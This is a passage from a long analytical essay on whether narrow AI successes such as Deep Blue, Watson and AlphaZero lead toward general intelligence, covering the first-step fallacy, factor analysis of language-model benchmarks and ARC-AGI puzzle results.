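AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In the full evaluation of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. During those four hours of training, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games, but the finished program needed only four such chips to play.

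AlphaZero improved itself in a limited sense, by learning from its own games, but it never changed how it learned. The same method worked for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but skill at one game did not carry over to another, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each. The developers conceded that AI systems often failed "when presented with even slightly modified tasks". The method came from DeepMind's earlier work on Go. Cheap chess programs had been on phones for years when AlphaZero appeared, but they contributed to it mainly as an opponent.

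### How Watson answered a question

Watson had a broader task than Deep Blue. *Jeopardy!* clues cover almost any subject and often contain puns or puzzles. IBM's earlier question-answering system got 13 per cent of the clues right after researchers spent four weeks adapting it to the show. They eventually replaced nearly all of it with a new design, DeepQA, which *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes in detail.

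Before the show, the team loaded Watson with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and software added related passages from the web. Watson had no internet connection while it played.

Watson's first step was to analyse the clue. Different programs worked out the grammar, flagged puns, split complicated clues into simpler ones and looked for a word naming the type of answer. In a clue asking for a maneuver invented in the 1500s to speed up chess, that word is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. The team found 2,500 different words of this kind in a sample of 20,000 clues. The 200 most common covered fewer than half of the clues, so writing special rules for each type would have been of limited use.

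Watson then searched its library and extracted several hundred candidate answers. For about 85 per cent of questions, the correct answer was in the top 250. If it was missing from the candidates, the later steps could not produce it. A quick filter cut the list to about 100.

Watson then searched for evidence for each remaining candidate by adding it to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs assessed the results. One clue concerned a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and a passage in the library read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Programs that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, but a program that compared the grammar scored Nixon higher because he was the object of "pardoned". Others checked places and dates, so they could rule out Thoreau, born in 1817, as a tax collector in 1594.

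In the last step, Watson merged duplicates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each candidate's scores into a confidence level. It had learned from old questions with known answers how to weigh the scores. If its confidence in the best candidate was high enough, Watson pressed the buzzer.

All this took two hours per question on one processor. Different processors could score different candidates at the same time, so 2,500 cores cut this to between three and five seconds. In tests on clues it had not seen, Watson got about 85 per cent right when it attempted only the 70 per cent it was most confident about.

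In the televised match, Watson won $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*. It answered "Toronto" in a category called US Cities, with five question marks to show its low confidence. The winnings depended on only two games, and partly on betting and buzzer speed, so the earlier tests are better evidence of Watson's ability. IBM and the show's producers had agreed to exclude clues with pictures or sound.

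Ferrucci and colleagues tried DeepQA on a second task, plainer questions from TREC, a long-running series of research competitions. The unchanged system answered about 35 per cent correctly. After engineers spent a few weeks adding components from older systems and retrained the ranking step on TREC questions, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly. DeepQA was more adaptable than Deep Blue, but engineers had to adapt it, and both tasks asked for short factual answers.

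### Watson goes on sale

IBM shrank Watson faster than Kurzweil had expected. He had thought it would take about seven years for one server to do the work of Watson's 90. In January 2014, less than three years after the match, IBM announced that Watson was 24 times faster and had shrunk from the size of a master bedroom to that of three stacked pizza boxes. The company had started selling products based on Watson in 2013, and that November it announced a cloud service on which outside developers could build their own applications.

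Kevin Kelly visited IBM's laboratory for his 2014 *WIRED* article. By then, several hundred copies of Watson were running in the cloud at once. Kelly described the symptoms of an illness he had once caught in India, and Watson correctly ranked giardiasis as the most likely diagnosis. His article forecast that AI would be sold as a utility, like electricity, with customers buying as much as they needed, mostly from two or three large companies.

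Kelly's forecast that AI would be sold like a utility has held up well, as businesses now buy it through the cloud and pay according to use. He was less accurate about what they would buy. He thought that 99 per cent of the AI people encountered over the following decade would be specialist systems that could, say, translate languages but do little else. By 2024, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that could translate, write code and discuss medical symptoms. Narrow systems that filter spam and recommend videos may still have accounted for most encounters with AI, but they were no longer the main product on sale.

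IBM's biggest investment in Watson was in medicine. It set up a division called Watson Health in 2015 and spent about $4 billion on companies with medical data and software. One of the best-known projects, a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, was already in trouble. The center had spent $62 million on it, as University of Texas auditors later reported, and shelved it before doctors used it to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by another product, Watson for Oncology. IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell much of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

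DeepQA's design helps explain the failure. The answer to a quiz clue is a short phrase that somebody has already printed, and the ranking step can learn from thousands of old clues with known answers. But no document contains the right treatment for a particular cancer patient. Medical records are full of abbreviations and gaps, and experts often disagree about what to do. According to STAT, IBM trained Watson for Oncology on a small number of invented cases rather than real patient data, and its recommendations reflected the views of a few specialists at one New York hospital. There were also practical problems. MD Anderson, for example, changed its patient-records system during the project, and the adviser didn't work with the new one.

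IBM describes Watson as a success after the quiz and says roughly 70 per cent of the world's financial institutions use it. IBM's examples include analysing satellite images to measure water use. A program that ranks passages of text can't do that, so "Watson" had evidently become a brand name for many different products. Their sales are weak evidence of whether DeepQA worked outside the quiz.

### Was Watson on home computers by 2021?

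Kurzweil expected Watson's ability to reach personal computers around 2021. One rough check is TriviaQA, a large set of questions written by quiz enthusiasts, which AI developers often use as a test. When DeepQA had to answer every *Jeopardy!* clue in 2010, it got a little over two thirds right. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 71 per cent on TriviaQA in 2020, but it was far too big for a home computer. In September 2023 the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, which scored 70 per cent and which anyone could download and run on a good home computer. The larger version of Gemma 3n, which Google designed for phones and released in 2025, also scored 70 per cent.

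The comparison probably favors the language models somewhat. TriviaQA questions are more plainly worded than *Jeopardy!* clues, and some may have been in a model's training text. Watson also had to decide when not to answer, whereas small language models often state wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Even so, home computers were probably close to Watson's level by 2023 or soon after, which makes Kurzweil's forecast only a few years too early.

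He was further off in predicting that the cloud would bring Watson's ability to most people much sooner. Businesses could rent Watson within three years, but the public had only search engines and voice assistants, which handled simple factual questions. ChatGPT became available in November 2022, less than a year before Mistral 7B.

Kurzweil was also wrong about which technology would arrive. No company sold DeepQA for home computers. Mistral 7B is a single neural network, and the facts it picked up in training are spread across its seven billion adjustable values. It does not search a library or score a list of candidate answers, as DeepQA did. This technology grew out of research on neural networks for language and translation, especially the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Faster chips made it practical to train such networks, so the hardware trend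 Kurzweil relied on did help. But the spread of Watson did not produce them, just as the spread of chess programs did not produce AlphaZero.

Many chatbots now resemble DeepQA in one way, which is that they search the web before they answer, much as Watson searched its library. But question-answering systems older than Watson also searched before answering, including the IBM system that managed 13 per cent. In 2023 IBM launched watsonx, a set of products built around language models.

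## Is a narrow success a step toward general intelligence?

Chess programs and Watson became cheap without becoming more general. Critics had warned since about 1960 that early successes in AI often don't lead to further progress, and they called the mistake of assuming otherwise the "first-step fallacy."

### The first-step fallacy

The name goes back to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. Researchers had quickly built mechanical dictionaries, programs that looked up each word and printed its equivalent in another language, and many thought they would soon have a working translator. Bar-Hillel concluded that they had solved many problems, but only the easiest ones. His best-known example of a hard one was the sentence "The box was in the pen", about a child's toy box. To realise that "pen" means a playpen here, a translator has to know that a toy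 box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, which isn't in any dictionary.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quoted Bar-Hillel's assessment and reported that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. Programs still couldn't choose the right word from context. Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and later disappointment in other areas of AI. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a program he had helped write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

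Dreyfus objected in particular to two researchers who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. His brother Stuart, an engineer, made the same comparison with a monkey. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Stuart's version and Dreyfus's 2012 definition of the fallacy. He described it as the belief that AI researchers have been "inching along a continuum" from the start, so that every improvement, however trivial, counts as progress.

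A monkey climbing a tree gets a little closer to the moon, but it can climb no further than the top, and its speed on the way up doesn't show that this limit is coming. Dreyfus contrasted this with accelerating toward the speed of light, where each gain is harder than the last but progress never stops suddenly. Judging whether Watson was a step toward general intelligence requires knowing how far its method could go with more work, and its quiz score is poor evidence of that.

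Dreyfus thought that progress from narrow successes would stop at common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) examined STUDENT, a 1960s program that solved algebra problems written in English. STUDENT looked for words such as "times" and "equals" and turned the text between them into equations, so it treated "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication. The method worked because every text it received was an algebra problem, but Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had written that the program "understands English". Companies had similar trouble in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. Mitchell explains that these often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense, which they had never put into the rules.

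### Why chess looked like a step

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, collected similar claims about three later systems. Admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and the language model GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". She argues that all three claims rest on the mistaken belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

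In her view, people also misjudge which tasks are hard. They find chess difficult and conversation easy, so a machine that wins at chess seems to have done the hardest part already. Conversation has usually been harder for machines than chess, but people overlook this because they are unaware of most of the work their brains do when they talk or look around a room. Even experts made this mistake. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Programmers instead reduced chess to a search through a tree of possible moves.

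Mitchell's warning is sound, but it doesn't settle any particular case, and her three machines differ greatly. Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3 could attempt translation, arithmetic and quiz questions without retraining, after seeing a few examples of each. Anyone who called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence could at least cite this range as evidence.

### Did Watson understand, and did it lead anywhere?

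Watson's critics claimed that it didn't understand the clues it answered and that building it had brought nobody closer to general intelligence. These claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other.

The philosopher John Searle wrote a 2011 Wall Street Journal article headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", which the blog post *Just FYI* excerpts. In it, he imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and English instructions for manipulating them. He knows no Chinese, but if the instructions are good enough, people outside the room will get sensible Chinese answers to their questions, even though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. He concludes that a computer doesn't understand anything either, because it also just follows rules for manipulating symbols.

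This argument applies to Watson however good its answers are, and it would apply equally to a program that outperformed every human scientist. It therefore doesn't help predict whether anyone will build such a program. Superintelligence, in the sense Kurzweil needs, depends on what a machine can do.

Hofstadter objected to how Watson worked. Business Insider's *A Brilliant Scientist Would Like To Remind You That Watson And Siri* (2014) quotes him as calling it "basically a text search algorithm connected to a database". *Hofstadter on Watson and Siri* (Durusau, 2014) reproduces more of the interview, including his verdict "absolutely vacuous". He accepted that machines could do things that seem intelligent, such as playing chess well, but denied that this was thinking.

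He later became much less sure how capable machines would become. In Quartz's *Q&A*, he explains that he used to picture their ability levelling off just below the human level. After the victories of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, he began to wonder whether computers would pass people and keep improving, as they had in chess. The prospect frightened him. His low opinion of Watson didn't rule out this fear, because a machine could outperform people without understanding anything.

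Sean Kelly, a Harvard philosopher (not Kevin Kelly of *WIRED*), and Dreyfus argued in *Watson Still Can't Think* (2011) that Watson's lack of understanding also affected its answers. Their example was its most famous mistake, answering "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities" when the right answer was Chicago. Watson had learned from old clues that a category is only a weak guide to the type of answer. A clue under "U.S. Cities" might ask what made Rochester, New York, grow, and the answer would be the Erie Canal. Watson therefore treated Toronto's being in Canada as only mild evidence against it. A person sees that the mismatch with the category doesn't matter for the canal but rules out Toronto. "Past frequency is simply no guide to relevance," they wrote. They thought people can judge what is relevant because things matter to them, while nothing matters to a computer.

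The New Atlantis (2011) made both claims. It listed more than a dozen of Watson's mistakes and weak guesses, such as answering "leg" when a clue asked for the anatomical oddity of a gymnast who was missing a leg. It concluded that Watson had no true understanding and brought nobody closer to building a machine like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. A reader agreed that Watson had no understanding but pointed out that no other system had any either, so its absence couldn't show that Watson hadn't advanced the field. The reader added that IBM had explained the Toronto answer by saying that Watson got the clue right if the clue itself included the words "US city".

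Ben Goertzel wrote in his IEET article that Watson simply matched the text of a question against large amounts of possible answer text. He said that human intelligence combines language with abstract reasoning, sensory imagination, learned habits and new ideas, and that a design like Watson's "barely scratches the surface". He still expected later machines to use Watson's technologies, so Watson could be a step toward general intelligence in the weaker sense of supplying components for a general machine, without being an early version of one.

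Boris Katz, a researcher at MIT, had reason to praise Watson because IBM had used ideas from START, the question-answering system he developed in the 1980s. MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011) quotes him as calling Watson a great achievement but "not yet the holy grail". In a later interview with the magazine, he worried that the field depended on decades-old ideas that wouldn't produce machines with real intelligence.

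These doubts about Watson's design proved right, since the language models that overtook it came from a different line of research. Kelly and Dreyfus's broader claim about frequency has held up less well, because language models also learn from statistical patterns in text, yet they are far better than Watson at identifying the relevant details of a question.

### Kelly's missing ladder

Kevin Kelly rejects an assumption behind even Dreyfus's moon joke, that intelligence advances in a single direction. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of his 2017 essay on his site The Technium, he suggests trying to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Nobody has a scale for this. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is very bad at most other things. Kelly expects AI to branch out in the same way,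 into many kinds of mind that are better than people's in some respects and worse in others. If he is right, there is no single scale on which Deep Blue and Watson were early steps.

He adds that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so intelligence probably has a limit too, and people may already be close to it. This point is weaker because a limit can be far above the human level, as it is in chess, where programs have long played much better than the best humans.

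Minds can still be compared skill by skill, according to the reply to Kelly from CITP, the Princeton policy center. Its author expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension of intelligence after another, rather than all at once. On that view, each narrow success is a small but real step. Whether such steps ever add up to general intelligence depends on how much work each takes. If engineers have to design a new machine for every task, they will never finish, because people keep coming up with new tasks.

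### What a success reveals about the method

Roitblat argues that a machine's success at a task doesn't show how it succeeded. Even if any machine with general intelligence would pass a certain test, a machine that passes it may not have general intelligence, because it could have used a method designed for that one test. Inferring general intelligence from the result is a logical mistake called affirming the consequent.

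A puzzle that Roitblat discusses shows how different two successful methods can be. Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off a checkerboard leaves 62 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover them exactly. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. It could also use the fact that opposite corners have the same colour. The remaining board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one of each, so the dominoes can't cover it. Both methods give the right answer, but the argument about colours also works on a larger board, where the search would have to start again.

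Roitblat also says that people usually do the hardest part before the machine starts, by turning a messy problem into one with definite moves and a clear goal. Chess programmers did this by treating the game as a tree to search, and IBM's engineers did it by writing Watson's scoring programs.

His logical point rules out certainty, but a success can still be evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much:

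odds of a general method after a success = odds before × P(success | general method) / P(success | special method).

Suppose engineers have built a machine for a quiz that a general method and a specialized one would each win 90 per cent of the time. Because the two chances are equal, a win doesn't change the odds that the machine's method is general. Now suppose the machine attempts a task its makers never had in mind, where a general method would succeed 50 per cent of the time and a specialized one 5 per cent. A success multiplies those odds by ten. A televised victory that engineers spent years preparing for can therefore be weaker evidence of generality than a modest result on a task nobody prepared for.

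### Replies to the critics

Kurzweil has long complained that people value each achievement less once a machine manages it. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. He thought people would then have to think more highly of computers, less highly of themselves or less highly of chess, and he expected the last of these.

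The complaint fits Dreyfus fairly well. In 1965 he argued that a good player "zeroes in" on the promising part of the board before working through any moves, and that programs fail at tasks that need this kind of awareness. After Deep Blue won without it, Kelly and Dreyfus wrote that the machine used something like brute force, which most AI researchers found neither intelligent nor even interesting. But people can have a good reason to downgrade a task. Deep Blue showed that a fast enough search can replace whatever human champions do, which is a discovery about chess. For a fair argument, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what would count as a step.

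Daniel Kilov (2026), a researcher at the Australian National University, argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that Mitchell and two colleagues had too flattering a picture of human intelligence in their 2025 paper. They think intelligence means doing "more with less", as when physicists use one inverse square law to describe both gravity and electric forces. They regard a machine with many separate skills as a mere collection of calculators. Kilov replies that most human skill is also a collection of separate abilities.

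His evidence includes a 1980 study in which people had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. In one experiment, which presented the story as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another, the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and all of them found the solution.

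Experts aren't much more flexible, according to the research Kilov cites. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than anyone else at *Where's Waldo?*. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov concludes that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", a system of perhaps millions of specialised modules with no general principle uniting them. He argues that such a system should count as intelligent if people do.

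Kilov gives good reasons not to expect a machine's skills to transfer freely from one task to another, since people's often don't. If he is right, narrow successes could add up to general intelligence one skill at a time. But his evidence doesn't show that a machine can be general without some way of learning new skills. His experts all acquired their skills with the same kind of brain. A neurologist could have used the same brain to learn cardiology instead, and she would then be good at diagnosing heart patients. Deep Blue had no way of acquiring a second skill, and Watson needed engineers to adapt it even to a different set of factual questions.

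Another reply is that the first-step fallacy concerns only what an early success proves, and gives no reason to think the goal is impossible. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, made a related charge in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of human thinking is beyond computers, and that no such proof has been generally accepted.

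Dreyfus admitted in his 1972 book that impossibility was hard to prove, but he thought the disappointing results were enough evidence that AI research was on the wrong track. He also pointed out that people eventually made gold from lead and landed on the moon, but only after they gave up alchemy and stopped trying to reach the moon by climbing trees. Machine translation has since succeeded through a similar change of method. Programs now routinely translate sentences like Bar-Hillel's using neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, rather than larger mechanical dictionaries.

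### Three tests for a real step

The arguments on both sides suggest three tests that people could agree on in advance.

**The same method carries over to new tasks.** The builders give the system different data or rules but keep its design. In the 1960s, Minsky similarly suggested that anyone evaluating an AI program should ask how to extend it to larger domains. If a team of engineers needs several years to extend it, the generality comes mostly from the engineers.

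**Skill transfers without retraining.** The finished system does something useful on a task it never practised. Mitchell argues that anyone who has really learned something can use it in different contexts. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, report that the philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly described intelligence as knowing "what to do when you don't know what to do". Given the failures Kilov collected, a fair test compares the machine with people on the same unfamiliar task rather than demanding perfect transfer.

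**The system keeps improving without redesign** as it gets more computing power, data or practice. It doesn't get stuck on the harder problems that remain, the way the mechanical dictionaries did.

| System | Same method on new tasks | Transfer without retraining | Improvement without redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No, its chips were only for chess | No | Yes, with faster search, but only at chess |
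| Watson | Partly, after engineers added components | Partly, to plainer factual questions | Limited, since engineers wrote its scoring programs |
| AlphaZero | Yes, for chess, shogi and Go | No, each game needed its own network | Yes, by playing itself, but only at one game at a time |

Chess programs improved for decades without becoming more general, so continued improvement is little evidence of progress toward general intelligence unless the system also passes one of the other tests. AlphaZero did best on the test of whether a method carries over to other problems, but all its games had exact rules and a clear result, which most human work lacks. Even a system that passed all three tests might stall short of human level, because progress with a method doesn't show that the method can get all the way there.

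The test of transfer is the hardest to run on a language model, because a model trained on much of the internet may have had training data very like almost any task a tester can think of. Deep Blue didn't pose this problem, since it was obviously prepared only for chess.

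## Are today's language models general rather than narrow?

### One training task, many skills

IBM's engineers built Watson from many separate programs, but the developers of a language model train a single network on a single task, predicting the next word. At each point in the training text, the model gives some probability p to the word that really comes next, and training reduces the average of

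−log p.

This penalty is 4.6 if the model gave the right word a 1 per cent chance, 0.7 at 50 per cent, and zero at 100 per cent.

Predicting text well takes many abilities, because people write about nearly everything. A model needs arithmetic to continue "17 + 25 =", and it needs translation to predict an English sentence that follows its French original. It can't store an answer for every sum or sentence, so training favours methods that work in many cases. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how models trained to predict web text began to beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

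Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A program can mark the attempts if the problem has a known answer or if the model is writing code that can be tested. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning, notice mistakes and try again. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, but one language model is trained on mathematics, programming and many other tasks, so what it learns from one can help with another.

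Roitblat argues that language models also depend on human preparation. He says people supply things such as the training data, the network's layout, the feedback, the choice of problems and the prompt, while the machine only adjusts numbers. He cites a study that compared a model's medical diagnoses with those of doctors who had a model to help them. The researchers had refined their own prompt at length, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes, so the comparison partly measured the prompts.

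His list is accurate, but developers make many of these choices once and then use the same network for thousands of tasks. The exception is training data, because companies now pay for practice tasks in particular industries. Some of a model's range may therefore come from people preparing it for one job after another.

### One factor behind many scores

If language models are general, a model that does well at mathematics should also tend to do well at law and programming. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and proposed that a single general factor explains this.

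The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a standard test on which developers compare models. The researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They then look for one number per model that reproduces as many of the differences in the table as possible. The proportion it reproduces is the "variance explained". If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, a single component would explain

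(1 + (K − 1)·r) / K.

For five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.71, that is 77 per cent. With no correlation at all, it is 20 per cent.

The largest of these studies is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They started with 3,862 models from the sharing platform Hugging Face and removed near-copies, which left 591. The average correlation between tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found one dominant factor.

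| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after allowing for release dates |

In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test scores. The result for language models also holds outside English, as *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports 75 per cent across eight tasks in Danish. An early study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one. These were comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, although comprehension was moderately correlated with the other two.

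Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

Because of these correlations, Epoch AI combines benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduces the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then chooses the values that best fit the known scores using

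expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The index can compare two models that never took the same test by using other models that took both tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. It puts the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 159. A highly specialised model can get a low index value even if it is excellent in its own field.

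### What the correlations leave open

A general factor describes how abilities vary together but doesn't show how high they are. Ilić and Gignac mention that researchers have found one in dogs and deer. A set of models all far below human level could have one too. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the models' scores reflect intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skills learned from a huge amount of training text. They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" partly because none of their tests covered spatial ability.

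Some of the correlation arises because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate if the models come from very different years. Krakauer removed this effect by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. All the correlations stayed positive, so models that scored higher than expected on one test usually did so on the others. Krakauer suspects that abilities have become less correlated since late 2024, when developers started training models to reason at length. In that period, one factor explained 64 per cent of the variance, but the figure comes from only four models.

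Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one factor explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores.

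Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next-largest pattern in its data separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Around the end of 2025, the Claude models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, roughly as one would expect from a company that had concentrated on coding. This pattern was only borderline significant. A better test would be to give models an unusual task they weren't trained for and see whether the general factor predicts their scores, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

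The single scale also fails when people are added to it. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives an example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, skilled people without the specialist training scored 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model scored about 95 per cent. On abstract visual puzzles, most people score nearly perfectly and many models do badly. One number can't rank people and models correctly on both tests, so the lab used four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic ability (working through long tasks) and performance on older question sets. In late August 2026, the lab placed the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge but below human experts in fluid intelligence. However, it had only 6 per cent of the possible scores, and models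 soon improved sharply on the kind of test that defined fluid intelligence.

### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to colour an area yellow if green squares enclose it. The puzzles need no language and almost no factual knowledge.

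Most systems scored below 20 per cent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, often combine several rules. People can still solve them, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) cites tests in which at least two people without special training solved each task.

In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score for each level depends on the number of actions taken. If a typical successful person needs 20 actions and a machine needs 40, the machine's efficiency is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25 per cent. Random trial and error therefore earns very little, even if it eventually works. When the test came out, people could solve every game, and the best language models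 scored under 1 per cent.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, now reports results for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. The adapted one uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI had objected to the standard set-up in July 2026 in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

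| Model | Date of result | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
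| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the standard scores for the two November models in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's list doesn't label the set-up behind Claude's 97.7 per cent, but it must be an adapted one, since the standard score is 79 per cent.

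ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much memory matters. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting in the adapted set-up, but 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard one. The adapted set-up is the fairer comparison with people, because it gives no hints about the games and lets the model remember its earlier moves, as human players do. The standard scores suggest that the models still have trouble deciding what to write down.

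With its memory preserved, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. It had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after they could win. The model invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were and which moves changed them.

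These results are much stronger evidence of generality than Watson's quiz score, because the models had to learn rules that nobody had given them. But they don't show that skill at one kind of puzzle carries over to another. In July, GPT-5.6 solved more than nine in ten of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 7.8 per cent on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In November, a smaller model from another company, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7 per cent on the grid puzzles and 2.6 per cent on the games.

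Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The final test games are secret, but anyone can play 25 demonstration games and build others like them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on that genre of game. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the pattern didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

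ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, which most other problems lack.

### The Riemann hypothesis

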